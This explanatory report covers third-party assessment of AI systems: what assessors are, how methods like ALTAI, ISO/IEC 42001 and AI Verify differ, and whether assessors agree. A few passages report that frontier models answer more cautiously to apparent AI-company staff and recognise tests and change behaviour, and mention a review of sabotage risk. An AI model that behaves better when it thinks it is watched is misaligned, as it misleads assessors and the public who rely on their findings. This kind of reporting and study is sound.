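# Third-party assessors of trustworthy AI: how their results can be compared and who holds them to account

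## What is a third-party assessment of AI, and who carries it out?

A third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that develops or deploys it, by a person or body other than that organisation, its customers or its business partners. The examiner is called the assessor, and the organisation is called the assessed party. The outcome may be a test score, a list of faults, a written opinion or a certificate. Regulators, insurers, investors and companies that buy AI software want these findings because they can seldom look inside the product themselves.

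Trustworthy AI is the usual name for the set of properties that assessors look for. Lists of these properties vary, but most include fairness (the system does not treat some groups of people worse without good reason), robustness (it keeps working when inputs are unusual or malicious), transparency, privacy, safety, human oversight (a person can step in and overrule it) and accountability (somebody answers for what it does). No single test covers them all. For example, comparing a system's error rates for men and women does not test whether an attacker can extract personal data from it. Two assessors may therefore both report on "trustworthiness" without having examined any of the same properties.

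### First, second and third parties

The terms first, second and third party come from product certification and describe the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. A developer that tests its own model is a first party. A bank that tests a credit-scoring model before buying it is a second party, because it is a customer with a stake in the result. A third party has neither relationship, though it may well charge the party it assesses, as certification firms commonly do.

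Certification specialists treat a paid audit firm as a third party, but writers on AI often define the term differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, counts paid contractors as second parties and reserves "third-party" for people who have no contract with their target. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, calls audit firms the second party and the accreditors who check them the third.

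The label "third-party" has commercial value. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, hired two academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. It then marketed the published study as a third-party audit, although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many members of the research conference that accepted the paper objected in an open letter. Under the certification usage, the fee alone would not have disqualified the study as a third-party audit, but co-authorship by the company's own employees is hard to reconcile with either definition.

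The usual reason for using an outside assessor is to avoid a conflict of interest, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) builds its procedure around a third party for that reason. But not every outside assessor serves this purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions for external assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or capacity the developer lacks. An outside biologist who designs a test for a developer's safety team does useful work, but mostly as an extension of that team.

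### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Several words for assessment work have distinct meanings, though people tend to use them interchangeably in everyday speech. Software that ranks job applicants can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | With hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model or system does, with or without a pass mark | The assessor feeds in thousands of invented applications and counts how often the software favours men |
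| Audit | A systematic examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion on whether the subject meets them | The assessor compares those counts, and the vendor's records, with a written limit and gives a verdict |
| Certification | A written attestation by an assessor that a product, system or organisation meets a standard | The assessor issues a certificate that the vendor can show to buyers |
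| Accreditation | A formal finding, by a body above the assessor, that the assessor is competent and impartial for a defined task | A national body examines the assessor's staff and procedures and leaves the software alone |
| Assurance | The whole activity of producing evidence on which others can rely | All of the above |

Few people in the field keep to these meanings. The accounting firm EY notes that "AI assessments" are sometimes called "AI audits" or "AI assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as systems, and adds "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used in training. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover all these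 activities. Sullivan complained to Fathom that the phrase "AI audit" is "so semantically charged it's almost impossible to know" what a speaker means by it.

### The chain of roles

Suppose a British vendor of the hiring software wants to reassure its customers. It hires BSI, the British Standards Institution, whose service tests algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. BSI's testers measure bias by methods from an international technical standard, so that they do it the same way each time. UKAS, the national accreditation service, oversees assessors of this kind by confirming that they test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. The people who rely on the report are the employer choosing between products, perhaps a regulator, and the applicants, who will probably never see it.

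For AI, the upper part of this chain is weak. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the BSI service and the role of UKAS, but concluded that the market was not yet mature enough to realise the full benefits of accrediting AI assurance firms. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. An employer who doubts an assessor may therefore find no higher body to ask.

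### Four things to assess

A model is the trained network on its own. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, filters, connected tools and users. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that marketing a product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game" for whoever tests it.

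The other two objects of assessment are organisational. A management system is the set of routines by which an organisation runs its AI work: who approves a release, who records complaints, and how often staff revisit a risk assessment. A certificate attests only to these routines, so a certified firm can still sell a poor product. An assessment of a company's safety practices is more substantive, because the assessor checks whether the safeguards work, whether thieves could copy the model, and whether managers act on warnings.

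Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems within about a year of the best available, should examine the whole company. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about total risk from examining one component. For example, a model that a company uses only internally can cause harm that no test of its public products would reveal. But their review found that, as of December 2025, assessors concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, and comparatively few examined safeguards or safety culture.

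### Who the assessors are

Some third-party assessors are accounting, certification and security-compliance firms that expanded into AI, such as EY, Deloitte, BSI and the American firm Schellman. They know how to gather evidence, manage conflicts of interest and take responsibility for a written opinion. Knowing how AI systems fail is a different skill, and Fathom describes the two as belonging to separate professional communities. The wider British market for AI assurance, which includes companies that sell testing tools and advice, had more than 524 companies in 2024 and contributed about £1 billion to the economy, according to the UK government. Third-party assessors made up a relatively small part of that market.

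Specialist audit companies have audited AI from the start. Among the best known are BABL AI and O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA assessed HireVue, which screens job candidates as pymetrics does, by reading its documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. The academics who audited pymetrics had read code and run tests. Because the methods differed, a buyer choosing between the two products could not have compared the audits. HireVue made comparison even harder by releasing its report only under a non-disclosure agreement.

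Nonprofit evaluators work mainly on frontier models. METR, an American group that studies what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first to reach the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose for frontier audits (three of the paper's many authors worked at METR). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave when tested. In August 2026 its researchers reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. A model may therefore behave better with someone it recognises as an assessor than with the public.

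Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes have more access to models than most private evaluators, who can only send questions to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 to test models before release, and the developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

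Institutes also test models jointly, but an institute listed as a participant may not have run the models itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the roles of the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes in three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no published record shows that they ran a model.

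Academics and journalists often work without the assessed party's permission. In a widely cited case, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores that American courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that they wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The company that sold the scores could not limit what ProPublica examined or stop it from publishing the results. However, assessors who work without permission have poor access and face legal risk. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a federal computer-crime law "constantly hangs as a specter" over the automated collection of data from websites.

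### The 2022 field scan

*Who Audits the Auditors?* was the first broad attempt to count and question people involved in AI auditing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures, and sent an anonymous survey to contacts at all 189. They received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had personally taken part in an audit.

The survey found little common practice among auditors. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools; most had built their own, often for one kind of case. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal audit at a social media company. Auditors also tended to focus on what they could quantify. More of them assessed accuracy and fairness (77%) than the corporate environment and engineering process behind the system (51%).

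Disclosure was rare too. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven gave a link to any documentation and four to results, yet 82% of respondents favoured some disclosure of results. Part of the gap may be because the survey was anonymous and a link would have identified the respondent, but several auditors said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing. Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits. Formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 policy options, and 75 respondents put it last.

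These figures describe a small, mostly American group before ChatGPT, when the typical subject of an assessment was a hiring tool or a face-recognition system. Newer accounts suggest that the field has grown faster than its practices have become standard. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators of frontier AI typically work under confidential, one-off contracts, and that developers sometimes do not name them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members commission many of these assessments, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results difficult to compare.

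### Two problems that feed each other

Results from third-party assessments can be hard to compare. When one hiring tool passes and another fails, the reason may be the tools themselves or differences in the assessors, their methods and the scope they agreed. Assessors can also be hard to hold to account. In most places, anyone can offer AI audits without first showing an oversight body that they are competent and impartial, and they may face no consequences for a careless report.

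Buyers who cannot compare results have trouble telling a strict assessor from a lax one. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A lax assessor therefore loses no business and may gain some, because a vendor has an incentive to prefer a quick pass. A supervisor would also find it hard to show that a particular report fell short without a shared standard to judge it against.

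Weak accountability in turn makes results hard to compare, because nobody can oblige assessors to use common criteria or publish their methods. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with large AI developers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could both meet its terms with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Individual assessors can hardly close it themselves, since those who insist on disclosure may lose work. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not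 insist on it because clients "simply won't hire me".

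## How do the assessment methods differ?

An assessment method is a procedure for reaching a finding about an AI system or the organisation behind it. Methods differ in what the assessor examines, the criteria and evidence used, who judges that evidence, and the form of the result.

### Why there are so many

Assessment methods differ in large part because they serve different purposes. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for CDT, Bogen (2025) sorts the aims of assessment into four groups: to inform people about a system's traits and risks, to evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, to communicate its effects to outsiders, and to change how companies behave. Even a single technique, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad outputs, can serve different aims. A varied group of testers who are free to explore is better for discovering harms that nobody foresaw, while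 a few specialists with a fixed protocol are better for checking a known safeguard. The red teams behind two reports on the same chatbot may therefore have been trying to answer different questions.

Researchers who find the existing methods inadequate often develop new ones. At least three teams did so in 2026, after reviewing earlier methods and concluding that none was complete. Kim, Lai and colleagues developed an assurance framework at Carnegie Mellon University. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) presents a system of continuous monitoring, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for a new kind of certificate.

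The number of audit tools found depends heavily on what researchers choose to count. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines tools broadly, as any software, service, framework or other resource for conducting audits. The researchers began in August 2022 and collected 148 tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and similar sources. Keyword searches and references added 181 by October, and another 61 were added by September 2023, bringing the total to 390. Because the researchers searched in English, most of the tools come from Western organisations. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 study that counted 435 tools. Both studies included interviews with 35 practitioners, so the later one is probably an update of the same work.

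Lupo and colleagues included only frameworks for auditing AI systems. Their database search returned 20,973 records, of which they judged 124 worth reading in full. They kept 13 and excluded the rest, mainly because those articles were about using AI to carry out audits. In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) went through 392 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and based their findings on 34. The most common type of method was "conceptual", meaning a high-level proposal that lacks practical detail or that nobody has tested.

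Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments and Lupo and colleagues selected 13, but only one instrument appears on both lists. It is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Seven methods, step by step

The table sets out seven methods that differ widely.

| Method | Object | Criteria | Evidence | Judge | Output |
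|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (European Union) | An AI system | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI | Answers to a questionnaire | Normally the organisation itself | Confidential chart and recommendations |
| Z-Inspection | A system in its real setting | The same seven requirements | Scenarios, documents, discussion | A panel from several disciplines | Narrative report |
| capAI | A system over its whole life | The EU's AI Act and ethical principles | Internal records and test results | Normally the provider | Internal file, datasheet, scorecard |
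| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A management system | The clauses of the standard | Records and interviews | Certification body | Certificate |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | An AI system | Eleven governance principles | Software tests and process checks | The developer or a hired tester | Test report without a pass mark |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | The requirements of the standard | Records of controls, adversarial tests | Outside auditor | Certificate |
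| Carnegie Mellon framework | A system and how people built it | A maturity matrix | Interviews, data, code, documents | Outside assessor | Graded report |

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is the simplest method to carry out. An expert group set up by the European Commission presented it on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists seven criteria: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

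*How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes the procedure. An organisation brings together developers, data scientists, buyers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers, who answer questions under each of the seven headings. Some answers describe the system, some generate recommendations, and some are the team's ratings of its own compliance. An online tool turns those ratings into a chart that only the organisation can see. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes ALTAI as intended for external auditors too, but an auditor who used it would still need another way to check the answers.

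Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, takes its definition of trustworthy AI from the same expert group, as *E-LENS* (2025) points out. It has three phases. During set-up, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team and agree on the boundaries of the inquiry. In the assessment phase, the team writes scenarios of the system in use and notes problems in its own words, and only then matches each problem to one of the seven requirements. In the final phase, the team discusses conflicts between values, such as accuracy and privacy, and makes recommendations. Although ALTAI and Z-Inspection share their criteria, their findings have almost nothing in common, because ALTAI produces a chart of a company's own ratings and Z-Inspection produces a panel's written account.

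Luciano Floridi and colleagues designed capAI in 2022 for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. The provider reviews a system at five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It records detailed answers in an internal file, prepares a short datasheet for the EU's public database, and may also publish a scorecard for customers. The law was still a draft in 2022, so anyone using capAI now has to check its questions against the final text.

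ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as covering an organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operations, performance evaluation and continual improvement. Certification normally takes two visits. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the required procedures exist, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. A certificate usually runs for three years, with a check each year. ISO/IEC 42006 governs the certification bodies. The company proposes the scope and may leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it gives reasons, so two certificates can cover quite different activities.

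Organisations can also use the standard without seeking a certificate. This helps explain why McCormack and Bendechache group it with self-assessment questionnaires, while Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate it "strong" on assurance.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. A developer can run its software on a model to measure properties such as fairness and robustness. For principles that no program can measure, such as accountability, the developer completes a checklist and cites supporting documents. The report contains the measurements but no verdict, because AI Verify sets no ethical threshold. Readers must decide for themselves whether, for example, a gap between men and women in the model's results is acceptable.

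AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. An auditor examines the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. Assessors now pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an independent examination of how securely a service company handles customer data. With the two paired, the vendor doesn't have to produce the same records twice. A good SOC 2 report is not evidence that the agent gives safe answers. SOC 2 is voluntary, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how it became almost compulsory once corporate buyers began to demand it from suppliers.

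### The Carnegie Mellon framework and its tests

Kim and colleagues published their procedure in enough detail to show how an assessor reaches a grade. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The assessor then interviews them about every stage, from the original case for the system to its monitoring after launch, and meanwhile collects data, code, models and documentation.

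The assessor then fills in the maturity matrix, a grid of 41 rows, each covering one aspect of the work, such as whether the system fits the organisation's existing business processes. Each row gets two marks from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), one for process (what the team did) and one for outcome (what came of it).

A system's lowest mark determines its overall grade. A lowest mark of 3 or 4 gives grade 4, a 2 gives grade 3, and a 1 gives grade 2, which means that the system falls short of baseline industry expectations. A grade 2 may therefore reflect one serious gap or dozens. Grade 1 means that the assessor had too little access to judge. A system with grade 1 could be better than one with grade 2, so a buyer cannot use the four grades as a ranking.

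The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn. The other was a system to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, still in testing. Interviews with four people at the firm and seven at the agency revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. Staff at the firm said managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show activity in AI. A housing worker wanted to know how the model would affect people in need and had no way to find out.

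The researchers did not collect data, performance records or documentation in either pilot, so the outcome half of the matrix remains largely untested. Most of the six experts to whom they also presented the framework found it broadly sound. One considered it too general, and another could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research. Still, the framework has been tested more than most methods. An earlier review cited by Kim and colleagues found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

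### Published comparisons of methods

Lupo and colleagues scored their 13 frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations (how evidence is gathered) and audit. Three groups emerged:

- capAI and similar frameworks define a repeatable audit but depend on static documents.
- ALTAI and the NIST framework organise risks well but contain no audit method, and score 0 for audit.
- A few technical proposals gather evidence continuously, for instance in blockchain logs, but provide no standard for deciding what is acceptable.

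Only the authors' own system reached level 4 on all three counts, on a scale they had built to reward automated, continuous monitoring. The scores are useful for seeing which methods could monitor fast-changing AI agents, but they are a poor guide to which method gives the most accurate findings, because slow, careful inspections on paper lose points by design.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues used different criteria, including whether an instrument measures real-world impact and whether buyers can recognise its result. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "none" on both. CertifAIEd, a certification programme from the engineering association IEEE, scored "strong" for measurement, assurance and credibility and "partial" for everything else. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer mark, scored "strong" as a signal to the market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification based on outcomes, and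 their choice of criteria favours it. They also gave the NIST framework "partial" credit for assurance, where Lupo and colleagues gave it 0 for audit, though the two teams were not measuring quite the same thing.

### Dimensions of variation

Bogen offers a more neutral way to place assessments, along two axes. One is the scope of inquiry, which has four steps:

- An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, for example through interviews with people whom a system may affect.
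- A structured assessment works through a set list of harms.
- A focused assessment investigates one harm, or one procedural requirement, by whatever means suit it.
- A specific assessment applies a defined metric or requirement, such as the ratio between two groups' selection rates that New York City requires for hiring tools.

Bogen's other axis is independence, which depends on how much the assessed party controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public.

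How specific an assessment is doesn't determine how independent it is. A developer that runs AI Verify's fairness test on its own model gets a specific result with little independence. A Z-Inspection panel starts with a far vaguer question but can be much more independent. Precise figures don't show who chose the test or which results went unreported, though they may look more trustworthy than a panel's prose.

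Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed further distinctions in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about assessments of frontier developers. Some assessors generate facts, for instance by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Others judge what existing evidence implies about risk. These tasks take different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both. Assessors also differ in whether they judge today's risks or a company's readiness for later ones, and in whether their conclusions rest on facts they keep private.

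When a company discloses little, an assessor must also choose between giving it a low score and making a best guess. Guessing rewards companies that hide bad news, but low scores can make the assessor less credible. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for lack of disclosure, some Google DeepMind staff took the ratings less seriously. Kim and colleagues avoid this dilemma by giving inadequate access a separate grade, but the reader then learns nothing about the system.

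Buck also classified 13 assessments and proposals by how easily readers can compare their results across developers. Buck expects assessments that analyse evidence to be easier to compare than those that generate facts, but the classification gives this little support. Three of the six fact-generating examples are "easy" to compare, against two of the five that analyse evidence (the remaining two do both). Whether the assessor applies the same criteria to every company seems to be a better predictor. AI Lab Watch does this, while METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report examined one company's account of itself. Buck also expects developers to share less private information with an assessor whose findings will be used to compare companies.

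### One chatbot, three findings

In this invented example, a hospital is considering a triage chatbot. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to the emergency department. The vendor has commissioned three assessments.

A certification body audits the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001. Its auditors read the vendor's list of known risks, ask who approves new versions and trace a sample of complaints through its records. They find one lapse, the vendor corrects it, and the body issues a certificate.

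A testing laboratory gives the chatbot 2,000 made-up patient histories and compares its advice with that of a panel of doctors. Its advice matches the doctors' in 94% of cases, but it misses 18 of the 200 emergencies.

A Z-Inspection team of doctors, engineers, ethicists and patient representatives studies a trial of the chatbot at another hospital. The team reports that patients who speak little English give short answers, which the software tends to classify as mild symptoms. Night staff have stopped double-checking its advice. The team recommends adding an interpreter function and having a nurse review doubtful cases.

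The hospital cannot work out any of these findings from the others. If the chatbot had missed 60 emergencies instead of 18, the vendor could still have earned the certificate, as long as it had recorded the problem and handled it with a procedure that met the standard. The score of 94% would be the same if the vendor had no procedures at all. The night staff's habits matter to patients but cannot affect the score, because the laboratory tested the software without the staff. To turn the panel's report into a number, someone would have to estimate how many emergencies go unnoticed on an unchecked night shift, which nobody measured.

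The score also reflects an unstated choice to count every disagreement equally, including missed emergencies. A rival chatbot might agree with the doctors in only 92% of cases but miss just four emergencies. It would rank lower on overall agreement, though most hospitals would probably prefer it.

Assessors can use evidence from one another's methods, but each must still reach its own conclusion. The certification auditors could accept the laboratory's results as proof that the vendor tests its product, and the laboratory could write new histories based on the short answers that the panel noticed.

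### What crosswalks do

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore and NIST published one in 2023 for AI Verify and the NIST framework. A company that has worked through one framework can use the crosswalk to see which requirements of the other it has probably covered already, which documents it can reuse and what gaps remain.

Two assessments can cover matching requirements without producing equivalent findings. A crosswalk might link ALTAI's questions on robustness to the ISO/IEC 42001 clause on performance evaluation, since both concern whether a system keeps working as intended. But the developer's own team rates the answers under ALTAI, while an outside auditor looks for records under certification. Neither method fixes a maximum error rate, so a developer could satisfy both with a system that fails often. Two findings are equivalent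 only if the assessors examined the same version of the system for the same use, with similar evidence and the same threshold.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* compares its components with ISO/IEC 42001 and concludes only that they "can support" assurance work within a management system. Such a comparison, or crosswalk, becomes misleading when a vendor presents it as proof that passing one assessment amounts to passing another.

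### The case for variety

Replacing all these methods with one would be a mistake. A triage chatbot needs a test for missed emergencies, which would be meaningless for software that ranks job applicants. New kinds of systems need exploratory work, because a fixed test can find only the harms its designers had in mind. Bogen concludes that no single scope of assessment or degree of independence can serve every goal.

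A single method is also easier to game. When companies must score well on a metric to sell a product, they have reason to improve the score and neglect the problem it is meant to measure. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. If a vendor tuned its chatbot to the laboratory's 2,000 histories, a panel would still assess it by watching real patients use it.

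But variety lets the assessed party choose the method it expects to pass, and is hard to defend when the product and the use are the same. McCormack and Bendechache found inconsistent criteria even among similar methods in similar industries, and they call for benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each use. Methods could then still differ between uses, but results within one use would be easier to compare.

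People who agree on what to measure may still disagree on how to interpret the results. Bogen describes an outside monitor's fair-lending review of Upstart, an American lending company. The narrow question was whether another model could predict as accurately as Upstart's while putting some groups of borrowers at less of a disadvantage. The company and the monitor reached an impasse because they could not agree on how to account for statistical uncertainty.

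## Do different assessors reach the same result?

Two results are comparable when any difference between them comes from the systems assessed, not from the assessors or their methods. The most direct way to check this is to give several assessors the same system, because any difference in their findings must then come from the assessors, their methods or chance. Inter-assessor agreement is how often they reach the same finding, beyond what chance would produce.

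### Agreement beyond chance

Assessors who pass most of what they examine will often agree by accident. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 systems and each passes 80 of them:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| First assessor fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 systems: the 68 that both pass and the 8 that both fail. But two assessors who each picked 80 systems at random would both pass about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and both fail about 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two assessors, corrects for this:

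kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Although these two assessors agree 76% of the time, they seldom agree on a failure. The second passes 12 of the 20 systems that the first fails, so a vendor that fails once has good reason to try the other assessor.

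Kappa also depends on how many systems pass. If each assessor had passed only 50 systems and they had agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.52. The whole table is therefore worth publishing along with the kappa. *CUAAudit* (2026) used kappa to compare AI models that judge whether software agents have finished their tasks. It treats low values as a sign that the cases are ambiguous or that the judges rely on different unstated assumptions.

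No published study appears to have had several auditors independently audit the same deployed AI system. Laboratories in other fields compare their results through proficiency testing, where each one examines the same sample. Existing AI audits are a poor substitute because it is often unclear who carried them out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

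The available evidence comes from government institutes that tested the same models, and from studies of the people and programs that grade models' answers.

### Scope, indicators and weights

Assessors may reach different results because they chose different scopes. One of the academics who audited the hiring company pymetrics said that "overall, they passed the audit", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). But the audit covered only whether the software's choices were biased, not whether it selected people who would be good at the job. The auditor explained, "I'm not a cognitive scientist." A second auditor who tested that could have failed the product, and both verdicts would have been correct.

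Assessors with the same scope may still choose different indicators, meaning the things they count as evidence of a property. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested whether AI agents leak confidential data while doing office work. According to TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, the best of three agents was safe in 57% of runs and both safe and correct in 40%. The worst was safe in 14% and both safe and correct in 2%. An assessor could reasonably publish either the safe rate or the safe-and-correct rate as an agent's score for data protection.

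When an assessor combines several measurements into one, the result depends on how each is weighted. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which two agents were tested on tasks in French. Their pass rates on fraud were nearly equal, at 44% for Model A and 45% for Model B. On leaks of sensitive information, Model A's pass rate was 57% and Model B's was 24%. An assessor who cared mainly about fraud would rate the two about equal, while one who weighted both risks equally would rate Model A well ahead. France's institute concluded that testers should look at pass rates separately for each type of risk scenario.

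In commercial work, assessors usually agree on the scope, indicators and weights with each client. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good". That makes sense for a client with an unusual product, but two such assessments may differ on all three.

### Tests of the same model

Government institutes have run three joint testing exercises through a body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members from Singapore and Korea have also run an exercise of their own.

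| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; the US also tested 14 languages |
| Languages, results in February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
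| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models in the main test | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges |
| Singapore and Korea, 2026 | Each institute separately | Three unnamed models | Realistic office tasks |

The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they provide more evidence about testing than about the models. The pilot and the Singapore–Korea exercise are closer to a comparison of whole assessments than the exercises on languages and on fraud and data leaks, in which Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes mostly graded the answers.

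*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot in which three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics test. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. After exchanging code and reading one another's logs, the institutes traced the gap to how the test software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long it let the model write before cutting it off.

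After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than 60% of the errors in Singapore's original results disappeared. The institutes could find the cause because they were willing to share everything. Commercial assessors bound by confidentiality agreements may not be free to do that.

A second test in the pilot, of reading comprehension, produced a different kind of disagreement. It included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The scores were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. If each institute had tested a different company's product, and all three products had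 used the same model, readers would still have seen a gap of nine points between them.

This gap arose because the teams had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not remove the gap. The teams therefore reported a range of scores across different levels of effort, which describes the model better than any one of the three figures.

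Everyone in the pilot knew which model they were testing, but assessors of commercial products may not. A developer may update a model between two assessments, or a hosting company may quantise it (compress it to save memory), which can change its answers. Two assessors may then report results under the same product name for systems that behave differently.

### Graders

A program can check an AI system's answer to a sum against the correct one. But to decide whether its answers in a conversation about crime or medicine are acceptable, assessors use people or, increasingly, another AI model, known as an AI judge.

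In the languages exercise, AI institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked an AI judge's verdicts against those of human reviewers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

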